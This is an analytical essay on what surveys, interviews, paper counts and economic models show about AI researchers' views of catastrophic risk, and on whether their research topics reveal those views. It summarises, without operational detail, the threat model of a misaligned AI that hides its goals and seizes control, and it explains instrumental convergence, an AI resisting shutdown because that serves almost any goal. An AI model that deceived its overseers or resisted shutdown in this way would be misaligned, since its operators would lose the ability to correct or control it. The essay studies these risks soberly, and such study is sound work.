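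Both surveys can be right, even about the same people. A researcher might be sure that AI will spread misinformation and think there is a 5% chance that it will wipe out humanity. She would mention misinformation in the UCL team's open survey and answer 5% in AI Impacts' closed one. If every researcher were like her, nobody would mention extinction in the open survey, and the median in the closed survey would still be 5%.

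Answers to an open question show what comes to mind first, which may depend on recent news, and people who name one worry leave out others they might consider nearly as bad. A closed question collects a number from everyone, including people who had never thought about the subject before the survey, and for some of them 5% may mean only "unlikely but possible". Severity depends partly on probability, so the closed question is a better measure of how severe researchers think the risk is. The open question is better for learning what preoccupies them, and the answers give little support to the idea that AI researchers in general are preoccupied with extinction.

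Even small changes in a closed question can change the impression a survey gives. When Field surveyed 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. But depending on which result a journalist had, an article based on only one could report that experts are worried or that they think the worry is overblown.

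More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Unease about the pace of development has evidently spread well beyond safety campaigners. But a researcher might want a slowdown because of a 5% chance of extinction, a 50% chance, or the likely effect on jobs, so support for a slowdown doesn't show how great they think the danger is.

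### What safety specialists expect

AI safety specialists talk about takeover more than other researchers do, but they disagree about it. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews with 17 people from the field, held between March 2023 and February 2024. In the most common account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, someone builds a very capable system whose goals differ from its operator's. The system may hide this, and it eventually seizes control because control would help it achieve almost anything. Seven of the 17 accepted this account to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight were not necessarily sceptics, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone.

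Alex Turner, one of the two who objected, argued that language models had turned out to understand what people mean quite well. If you ask one for a short computer program in a few words, it will usually write roughly what you had in mind, unlike the literal-minded genie of older stories. He still thought a takeover was possible, but expected that a person would order it.

Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that AI would let a few people permanently hold most of the world's wealth and power, and she put the chance of that at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems embedded in banking and law would fail to follow society's rules, and that people would stop trusting those institutions. Someone who knew only that Belrose and Hadfield were AI safety experts would probably have guessed wrong about what worried them most.

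Several interviewees were reluctant to give a probability. They said that a more precise number wouldn't help solve the problem, and that it was enough to know the chance wasn't zero. Their choice of work is therefore a poor guide to how large they think the risk is.

These interviews are now old, and the interviewer warned at the time that opinions might have changed before publication. Field offers a slightly newer comparison between safety researchers and other researchers. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. For the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

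The groups were closer on whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 4.71, academics 3.95 and people in industry 3.71, so all three leaned towards yes. But only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of them had been in the same Cambridge fellowship programme, which also paid for the survey. The gaps are large enough that there is probably a real difference, but a sample of about ten people, mostly from one programme, can't show how large it is in the field as a whole.

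### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

Many safety researchers enter the field because they are already worried about AI, so their survey answers partly reflect who joins. If a hundred people who fear an AI takeover become safety researchers and then report that fear in a survey, their answers provide very little evidence about takeovers. Researchers' opinions deserve more weight if those opinions have changed since they joined the field, or if they rest on arguments and experiments that an outsider can check.

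Likewise, people who find the danger far-fetched choose other subjects and have little reason to read about it. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This idea, which is central to the case for expecting loss of control, is that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a system that books flights and a system that designs medicines will both fail if someone switches them off, so preventing a shutdown would help both reach their goals.

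Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with this research. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and the link between familiarity and opinion was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

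Two other results count against Field's explanation. Respondents each read one of four short passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction, and none of the passages changed their opinions much. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect of proper study, but if lack of knowledge mattered a great deal, the reading should have changed opinions at least somewhat. Also, 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so many must have arrived at a version of the idea without knowing it by name.

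Surveys also select for people who care about the subject, because they are more likely to respond. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded. Of the 826 people whom Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through other participants, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and some other participants volunteered. The group was still mixed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team's summary, lists staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes alongside policymakers and risk managers from financial firms. But all of them had worked on AI risk in some form, which people who dismiss the subject seldom do.

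Selection can also leave out the most pessimistic people. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* approached several members of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, but none was available. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, and nobody from MIRI could reply. The 17 interviews may well make the field look more divided about takeover, and less afraid of it, than it was.

These errors can't be subtracted from one another because nobody knows their size. The rankings are probably more reliable than the probabilities. If everyone on the Delphi panel was too worried about everything to a similar degree, all 24 figures would be too high but the order would be about right. The order could still be wrong, since experts rated only the subjects they knew and some subjects may attract more anxious people than others. Even so, misalignment would have been left out of the top five by mistake only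 if the panel was unusually calm about it or unusually anxious about several other risks at once.

### The ratings beside the research

If researchers divided their work by how severe each risk is, the risks experts rate highest would have the most papers. The table lists six risks from the Delphi study next to the closest subjects in the count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical measures | Closest research subjects (papers) |
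|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Tests for dangerous capabilities (55) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Safeguards (199), biorisk (3) |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Mostly economics, law and politics |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | Alignment training (457), scalable oversight (164), scheming and deception (34), AI control (9), model organisms (5) |
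| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Mostly economics, law and politics |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Truthfulness, which the count keeps separate from safety |

Research does not appear to follow the ratings. The subjects listed beside "AI pursuing its own goals" have 669 papers, about twelve times as many as tests for dangerous capabilities, although the panel thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to lead to catastrophe. This doesn't prove that safety researchers are fixated on rogue machines, because the paper counts in the last column depend on a good deal of guesswork about which papers belong beside which risk.

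The Delphi study sorts risks by what goes wrong, while the conference count sorts papers by research method. One method can help with several risks, so the table omits interpretability, adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which make up 53% of the safety papers. Six of the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* named mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network, as one of the most promising kinds of research. They and others hoped to use it to check models for deception before release, to watch for dangerous changes while a model is running, and to find out what went wrong after an accident. Adding all 657 interpretability papers to the row for "AI pursuing its own goals" would nearly double it, to 1,326. Adding them to dangerous capabilities instead would give that row 712 papers, more than the 669 for "AI pursuing its own goals".

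Papers on alignment training are just as hard to match to a risk. The techniques that teach a model to do what its makers intend can also teach it to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, so some of the 457 papers could belong in the weapons row instead. Papers meant mainly to improve a product would not belong under any of the six risks.

Power centralisation and competitive dynamics have no obvious counterpart in machine-learning papers because a new training method would not stop companies from racing each other or a few firms from growing too powerful. Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, liability rules and competition policy instead. Lawyers, economists and political scientists who study those questions mostly publish in their own journals, so a count of machine-learning papers would miss their work.

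## Why researchers may study dangers they do not think likely

Bostrom and Amodei have both explained why they write so much about what could go wrong with AI, and neither gives the likelihood of disaster as the reason. Bostrom told the podcaster Lex Fridman in an interview (*Nick Bostrom*, AI Podcast) that he wanted to stress the "huge positive potential" of machine intelligence because some of his writing had concentrated on the dangers. When he wrote *Superintelligence*, he felt that people were neglecting the question of what would happen if AI succeeded, and that someone needed to work out in more detail where the pitfalls were.

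Bostrom thought the situation had changed since his book Superintelligence came out in 2014. Many more people recognised the dangers, several research groups were working on alignment, and he now thought it important to bring the benefits back into the discussion. When Fridman suggested that people talked publicly about bad outcomes far more than good ones, Bostrom said this was possible but hard to measure.

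Whether a problem is neglected depends on how much other people work on it, so we can infer little from its neglect about how likely Bostrom thought disaster was. If four colleagues are checking a contract and none of them has read the appendix, it makes sense for a fifth to start there, even if she expects most of the mistakes to be elsewhere.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives four reasons for talking mostly about risks. He argues that market forces will bring AI and many of its benefits anyway, but that people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. He also thinks AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology, and he dislikes it when their leaders talk like prophets leading people to salvation. Finally, he finds that discussion of radical AI futures often sounds like science fiction, with uploaded minds and space exploration, so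 people take it less seriously.

Only leverage is a reason to choose one kind of research over another. The worries about propaganda, grandiosity and science fiction are about public speech, and would apply if Anthropic did no safety research at all. People may sound gloomier in essays and interviews than they are because they want to avoid sounding boastful or silly.

Amodei writes that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, just as they underestimate the benefits, and Axios reported in January 2026 that he was still deeply worried about the risks. But someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could give the same four reasons as someone who put it at 50%.

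### What a choice of topic reveals

Neglect and leverage both matter because they affect the marginal value of a person's work. A simple model shows how much an outsider can learn from people who choose their work this way. Suppose the total value of all research is

V = Σ vᵢ ln(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of researchers working on problem i, and vᵢ is a weight for how much good comes from work on that problem. ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the problems. A logarithm grows by the same amount each time its input doubles, so going from 10 researchers to 20 on a problem does as much good as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

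One more researcher on problem i adds about vᵢ/xᵢ to the total. If this ratio is higher for one problem than for another, moving a researcher from the second to the first increases the total. In the best division no such move helps, so the ratio is the same for every problem and the number of researchers on each is proportional to its weight. A problem with 6% of the total weight should get 6% of the researchers as its proper share.

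Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers. Of the 950 outside the safety community, 940 have already chosen to work on capabilities and 10 on safety. The other 50 belong to the safety community, want to do as much good as they can, and agree on what share of all AI researchers should work on safety.

| Safety's proper share, in their opinion | Ideal number of safety researchers | How many of the 50 should choose safety |
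|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0 |
| 3% | 30 | 20 |
| 6% | 60 | 50 |
| 30% | 300 | 50 |
| 90% | 900 | 50 |

If all 50 choose safety, 60 people out of 1,000 work on it, which is 6%. They should all choose it if they think its proper share is 6% or more. However far above 6% they put that share, their choice stays the same, because there are only 50 of them. The last of them to choose would think work on safety and work on capabilities equally valuable if she put the share at 6%, and her work on safety about 140 times as valuable if she put it at 90%.

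Every paper these 50 people published would be about safety, even though they might believe that 94% of AI research should be about making systems more capable. Their choice of topic gives only a lower bound on how important they think safety is. An outsider could learn their actual opinion only if some of them worked on safety and the rest on capabilities. If 20 chose safety, for example, the group would have to think that safety's proper share of research was 3%.

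A proper share also differs from a probability because the weight vᵢ depends on the severity of the harm and how much difference research can make. A researcher might therefore put the chance of an AI takeover at 1% and still give safety a large weight.

### How much a 1% risk is worth

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price treats it as a simple principle of risk management that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to quantify this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and concludes that even a 1% risk of extinction could justify spending a large part of national income.

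Jones starts from the way American agencies value safety measures, which the newsletter Platypus Economics explains with an example. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they spend $10 million and save one life on average. Agencies therefore value a life at about $10 million. Airbags cost about $1.2 million for each life they save, so they are well worth the money.

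At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per head in a year. But the money might not remove the risk, and people could spread the cost over many years. Jones therefore models a population that spends part of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest. The risk comes once, at the end of the period, and people who survive it enjoy the rest of their lives. If s is the fraction of income they spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

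s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L

In this equation, δ is the risk of extinction, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses cautious numbers, with an η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption. Their product is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

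His full calculation lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody does anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The risk arrives after ten years, and people give no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

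| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
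| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Because most of these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In 33.1% of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would not justify any spending.

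Jones shows that someone can consistently want far more work on the danger from AI while thinking there is a 99% chance that AI won't wipe out humanity even if nobody does anything to prevent it. He doesn't support the idea that every conceivable catastrophe deserves a research programme.

The exact percentages deserve much less trust. Nobody has measured what fraction of the risk a year's GDP would remove, so the baseline figure of one half is a guess. The value of a life is estimated from how people treat small risks to individuals, and they might feel differently about a risk that kills everyone at once. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Platypus Economics reports that he is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, though he wrote the paper before he went there.

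Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They ask how much a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay for AI that was certain to be safe. Even if the risk were about 1%, a figure they associate with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for being unworried, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. They conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research. But the 10% figure assumes the payment would eliminate the risk, which nobody can guarantee, and a research budget that reduced the risk only slightly would be worth much less. Jones's calculation is more useful here because it includes the possibility that the money achieves little.

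The same kind of economic reasoning can lead someone to favour AI development despite a high risk. Platypus Economics describes a case in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if they survived, but there would be a one-in-three chance that they had not survived. The gamble is worth taking if every 10% rise in income adds the same amount to well-being, but it looks terrible if extra wealth eventually stops improving people's lives. A capability researcher who accepted the gamble could therefore think catastrophe far more likely than a safety researcher who relied on Jones's baseline does.

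### Whether the model fits real researchers

The 50 researchers behave as they do because each doubling of the work on a problem brings the same benefit. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why this might be roughly true of a research field. He imagines a field with many separate problems, some of which take a month of work and others a century. If about as many problems take between 10 and 100 units of work as take between 100 and 1,000, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average, solving each group brings roughly the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as solving the one before.

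He tested how well the logarithmic rule holds when researchers don't know which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. For a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, the rule implies that the value of extra work halves as total work goes from 1,000 units to 2,000. In his simulation, it fell only to about 70% of its earlier level. *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), also by Cotton-Barratt, cites data on drug approvals, industrial experience and the history of research that fit the rule reasonably well.

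But he warns that the rule can fail when a field is new, as AI safety was when Bostrom wrote his book. It can also fail if one discovery matters much more than all the others. A complete solution to the control problem might be such a discovery.

The lower bound depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose total value grows with the square root of the number of researchers instead of the logarithm. The 50 should still all choose safety if its proper share is at least 6%, but a problem would need about a fifth of the total weight to merit that share. The lower bound on how important they thought safety was would therefore be considerably higher. If returns diminished faster than under the logarithmic rule, the bound would be lower.

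Returns may even increase. *Increasing returns to effort are common*, originally a private memo at Lightcone Infrastructure, argues that this is true of much of Lightcone's work. In a winner-takes-all contest, for example, extra effort is worth more the harder you are already trying. The memo is about one organisation's effort, so it is weak evidence about whole fields. But if a method for controlling AI were useless until it was nearly complete, 60 researchers might achieve nothing. The 50 could then sensibly work outside safety research while believing the danger was extremely serious.

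#### What people know about each other

Choosing by marginal value also requires knowing what everyone else is working on. Published counts of safety research disagree, and much of the work inside companies is secret. Suppose the 50 believe that only 10 outsiders work on safety when there are really 100. They might all join because they think safety's proper share is 6%. An observer who knew the true number would see 150 people working on safety and wrongly conclude that the 50 thought its proper share was at least 15%.

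People who decide separately can overcrowd a field even when their numbers are accurate. If safety's proper share is 3%, only 20 of the 50 should choose it. But each sees only 10 people working on it and correctly calculates that one more would do more good there than on capabilities. If they all decide on the same day, all 50 will choose safety. In this case, anyone who thought the proper share was even slightly above 1% would choose it, so the lower bound on the share they think is proper falls from 6% to about 1%. Real researchers choose over years and can see where others have gone, which should reduce the crowding.

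#### What people are good at

In the example, everyone is equally good at both kinds of work. If an engineer would get five times as much done on capabilities as on safety, she should choose safety only if she thinks its proper share is at least about 24%. A philosopher who would get five times as much done on safety should choose it even if he thinks that share is just over 1%. An engineer who gives up a successful career in capability research is therefore much better evidence of concern than a philosopher who writes about the ethics of superintelligence, although both may publish the same number of papers.

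There is little evidence about how easily people can switch. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, argues that when several problems all deserve work, personal fit will often determine which one a person should choose. It recommends new and poorly defined subjects to people with broad research knowledge who don't mind working without settled methods. It suggests that many others would lose too much by working on something that doesn't suit them. This careful advice seems plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how productive people are after they switch.

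#### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People sometimes misjudge their own motives, and the reason someone gives in an interview may have occurred to him only after he acted. Bostrom might have written about pitfalls because they frightened or fascinated him, and only later noticed that they had also been neglected. We can test a stated reason by seeing whether a person's recommendations change when the reason no longer applies. Bostrom passes this test, at least in what he says, because he called for more discussion of the benefits once the dangers had received more attention.

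Amodei's leverage argument is harder to reconcile with what he does. If market forces will bring the benefits of AI anyway, a company that wanted only to make the largest difference would not obviously need to build some of the most advanced systems in the world, as Anthropic does. Amodei may have other reasons for building them, such as gaining influence over how the industry handles risk, but leverage explains what he talks about better than it explains his company's business. His wish not to sound like a propagandist also deserves some scepticism, because warning that a system is powerful enough to threaten the world can also make it sound worth paying for.

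Neither man's testimony can therefore prove why he chose his subject. An outsider can still reject the inference from topic to belief, because a person who thought disaster unlikely would also have had good reasons to choose the same topic.

### What should happen as safety becomes less neglected

If neglect draws people to safety research, some of them should leave as others arrive. Safety's share of conference papers has risen steeply since 2019. In the example, suppose the number of outsiders working on safety rises from 10 to 80, while the remaining 870 work on capabilities. If the 50 researchers still think safety's proper share is 6%, they should all switch to capabilities, because the outsiders already exceed that share. If they think it is 10%, 20 of them should stay. All 50 should stay only if they think it is 13% or more.

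The people who remained would then be more worried on average than the original group, even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose half of the 50 had always thought the proper share was 6% and the other half 30%. Before the outsiders arrived, all of them worked on safety and their average estimate was 18%. Afterwards only the more worried half would still work on safety, and their average would be 30%. Someone who surveyed safety researchers before and after could get the impression that they were becoming more alarmed.

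Researchers show no sign of leaving AI safety in large numbers, since conference papers with a visible link to the safety community have become far more common. Those who believed that safety deserved 30% of all AI work would have had no reason to leave. Others may have concluded that the problem deserves a larger share now that AI systems are more capable, or may have built careers they don't want to abandon.

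The outsiders may also use the name "safety" for work on different problems. Much of their work is on interpretability and robustness, and very little is on AI control. Someone who cares mainly about systems that deceive their operators could reasonably consider that subject neglected even if safety as a whole is not. The model's prediction is therefore hard to test with figures for the whole field. It would be more informative to check whether researchers leave individual subjects that have become crowded.

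### The case for studying good futures

Some people who once argued for more work on existential risk, the best known being the philosopher William MacAskill, now argue for more attention to what happens if humanity survives. His *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series from Forethought, separates "Surviving", which means avoiding extinction, an AI takeover or a similar disaster, from "Flourishing", which is how good the future is if no such disaster happens.

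He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own opinions. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future after survival would be only 10% as good as the best people could feasibly reach. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that future, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the threats.

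The ratio depends heavily on the starting numbers, which are guesses. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, the supplement to the essays, improving the future has 1.9 times the scale of preventing disaster if the chance of survival is 65% and the future would be half as good as possible. The ratio is 9,801 if the chance of survival is 99% and the future would be 1% as good as possible.

Forethought also argues that a world that would have destroyed itself without someone's intervention is probably badly run in other ways, so its future is likely to be worse than average. In its example, a well-run world and a badly run world are equally likely. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one. The badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Before anyone knows which world they are in, the expected value of a future in which humanity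 survives is about 10%. But someone who has prevented a catastrophe is almost certainly in the badly run world, and the future they have saved is worth only about 1.9% on average. Forethought concedes that worlds at greater risk might sometimes have better futures.

The series makes an argument about neglect much like the one Bostrom once made for studying pitfalls. Most people don't want to die, so Forethought expects governments and the public to spend much more on preventing catastrophes as they understand the risks better. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting a tenth of a percentage point from the risk that everyone in the United States dies is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. There is no comparable demand for research on how people should divide up resources in space. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival,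 and that even people who worry about the long-term future give flourishing too little attention.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how to make the distant future better. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is also 10 to 100 times less tractable, which would roughly cancel the advantage from neglect. It thinks flourishing has about 100 times the scale, so multiplying these guesses would make work on flourishing about 100 times more valuable. But MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly comparable priority, and says he isn't more confident because of doubts about tractability. His caution seems wise, since each number could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

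There are small signs that people are listening. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, whose writer now works for Forethought, says the series dramatically changed his mind about what was best to do. *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announced a week of discussion of the essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible. That shows interest among people already inclined to take such arguments seriously, but not how many have changed what they work on.

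MacAskill is as good a counterexample as Bostrom to the idea that a researcher's topic reveals their forecast. He describes an 80% chance of survival as close to his view, which leaves about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe this century. That is higher than many people who work on preventing catastrophe would estimate, yet someone who knew only that he writes about how wonderful the future could be might take him for an optimist.

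### When the work does match the fear

Some prominent writers do focus on control problems because they think the risk is serious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean it. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, they explain that they are not gloomy about technology in general. They say they are more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and drug development, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They expect the future to be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

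Their fear and their campaign are specific to machines much smarter than people. They argue that researchers are likely to succeed in building such machines, that current methods give people very little ability to choose what the machines will aim for, and that most possible aims would be disastrous. A general pessimist would probably have written something alarming about nuclear power too. Their calm about other technologies makes it easier to believe that they write about AI because of what they think about AI, although it doesn't show that they are right.

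Yudkowsky and Soares also reject judging the danger by counting frightening and hopeful stories. A book full of stories about how the world will come to contain exactly eight whales, all purple, would not make that outcome more likely. They think stories in which superintelligence turns out well are similar, because each describes a narrow path among a great many others. Critics can dispute that comparison, since engineers are trying hard to make AI turn out well and nobody is trying to produce purple whales. But the point about counting applies equally to the hundreds of papers and essays on AI risk, which should be judged by their arguments rather than their number.

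Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but they don't think the case for strong action depends on their forecast. They write that even someone who thought the odds of extinction were about fifty-fifty would have more than enough reason for an aggressive international response.

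## How the difficulty of a problem affects the work it attracts

A grave danger may attract few researchers because nobody knows how to reduce it. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble" in the 1960s, and thought that good scientists study the most important problems they believe they can solve. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. But he counted a problem as important only if someone had a way to attack it. He thought Bell Labs was right not to work on time travel or antigravity, even though solving either would change the world.

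Researchers can also end up on easy problems for a bad reason. John Wentworth (2024) opens *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay criticising his own field, with the joke that gave the streetlight effect its name. A drunk man loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

The streetlight effect is named after a story about a man who drops his keys in a dark park but looks for them in the street because the light is better there. It would be sensible to start in the street if he thought there was a one-in-five chance that the keys were there and the park was too dark to search. His mistake is to search there when he knows the keys are somewhere else. Medawar and Hamming wanted scientists to consider both how much a solution would matter and whether they could find one, whereas people subject to the streetlight effect consider only whether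 they could find one.

### Three problems

Suppose researchers divide their time among three problems. Problem A is three times as severe as B or C but much harder to make progress on. If returns diminish logarithmically, as in the earlier example of the 50 safety researchers, each problem should get work in proportion to its severity multiplied by its tractability.

| Problem | Severity | Tractability | Product | Proper share of work | Share if only tractability counts |
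|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | 25% | 10% |
| B | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 50% | 60% |
| C | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 25% | 30% |

Suppose problem A is the most severe and problem B is a third as severe, but the right division of research gives A a quarter of the work and B half. Someone who judged severity by the amount of research would wrongly conclude that B was twice as severe as A, even though researchers had divided their work correctly.

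The last column shows the streetlight effect, in which researchers ignore severity and give A only 10% of their time instead of 25%. But B gets the most time either way, so an outsider who sees only that most researchers work on something easier than the gravest problem can't tell whether their judgement is good or bad. The outsider would need fairly accurate figures for severity and tractability, which nobody has for risks from advanced AI.

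How researchers divide their work depends heavily on their estimates of tractability. If A's tractability were 0.3, its product would be 18 out of a total of 36, and it should get half the work. Researchers who believed the figure was 0.1 would give it half as much as it should get. They might never discover their mistake, because the best way to find out whether a problem is tractable is for capable people to work on it.

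### What specialists consider important and solvable

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists for both kinds of judgement about 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score they call promise, which has a maximum of 25.

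| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
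| Tests for cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Most of these areas are about finding out what AI systems can do. The theory of why neural networks learn as they do ranked near the bottom. Tests for dangerous capabilities ranked well, although few conference papers are about them, so these specialists may well think the tests deserve a larger share of research than they get.

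The exact order is fragile because so few people rated each area. Forecasting new abilities came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. A single 4 instead of a 5 would have dropped it to third, and a single 3 to sixth. The figures for hidden abilities and for monitoring agents are more trustworthy because they come from 16 and nine people, respectively. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings, and describe the results as directional.

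Many of the raters were probably judging their own work. O'Brien and colleagues built their invitation list largely from researchers who had been first author on important papers in each area, and encouraged people to rate only areas they had expertise in. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether people favoured their own subjects. All but one of the 53 raters judged at least one area to be both important and tractable. This could mean that the field has promising areas, or that people rarely spend years on a subject they consider hopeless.

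#### Important but hard

The survey's summary describes eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, but the table of results has nine. The extra one is probably iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme for supervising strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones. The summary describes the eight as either applied security or deep understanding of models, and this scheme doesn't fit either description.

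Six of the nine are about security, such as controlling who has access to a model, protecting the supply chain, and stopping a model from copying itself to outside computers. The other three are iterated amplification, understanding how language models reason, and eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't independently check it.

Seven of the nine areas scored at least 3 for tractability, where 3 meant that a respondent neither agreed nor disagreed that the money would bring significant progress. Only access control and preventing models from copying themselves scored lower, at 2.75. "Not tractable" is therefore too strong a description of the ratings. Understanding how models reason scored 3.50 for tractability and a perfect 5 for importance. Those scores also put it on the list of the 15 most promising areas, although O'Brien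 and colleagues say they included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both.

The scale also can't represent very large differences in difficulty. In the example, B is six times as tractable as A, but the largest possible ratio on a scale from 1 to 5 is 5, and in practice it will be much smaller. A 4 for "agree" also doesn't mean twice as much progress as a 2 for "disagree". A funder can use the scores to list candidates, but not to decide how to divide a budget.

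A funder with $500 million and ten years might rank the areas quite differently. O'Brien and colleagues chose a small sum and a short period to help people who have to make decisions soon, and they acknowledge that this puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. They recommend larger programmes for security, lasting two to five years.

#### The 2026 security agenda

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives two separate rankings, one of what would do most for AI security and one of what would do most relative to the effort and money required. It draws on interviews with leaders from industry, government and civil society and on a workshop, which together involved more than 20 experts.

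A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, but it isn't among the six most cost-effective priorities. A free online collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. The collection would do less for security than a working deterrence strategy, but a small team could build it. Only two of the six most cost-effective priorities are also among the ten most important: systems for sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents.

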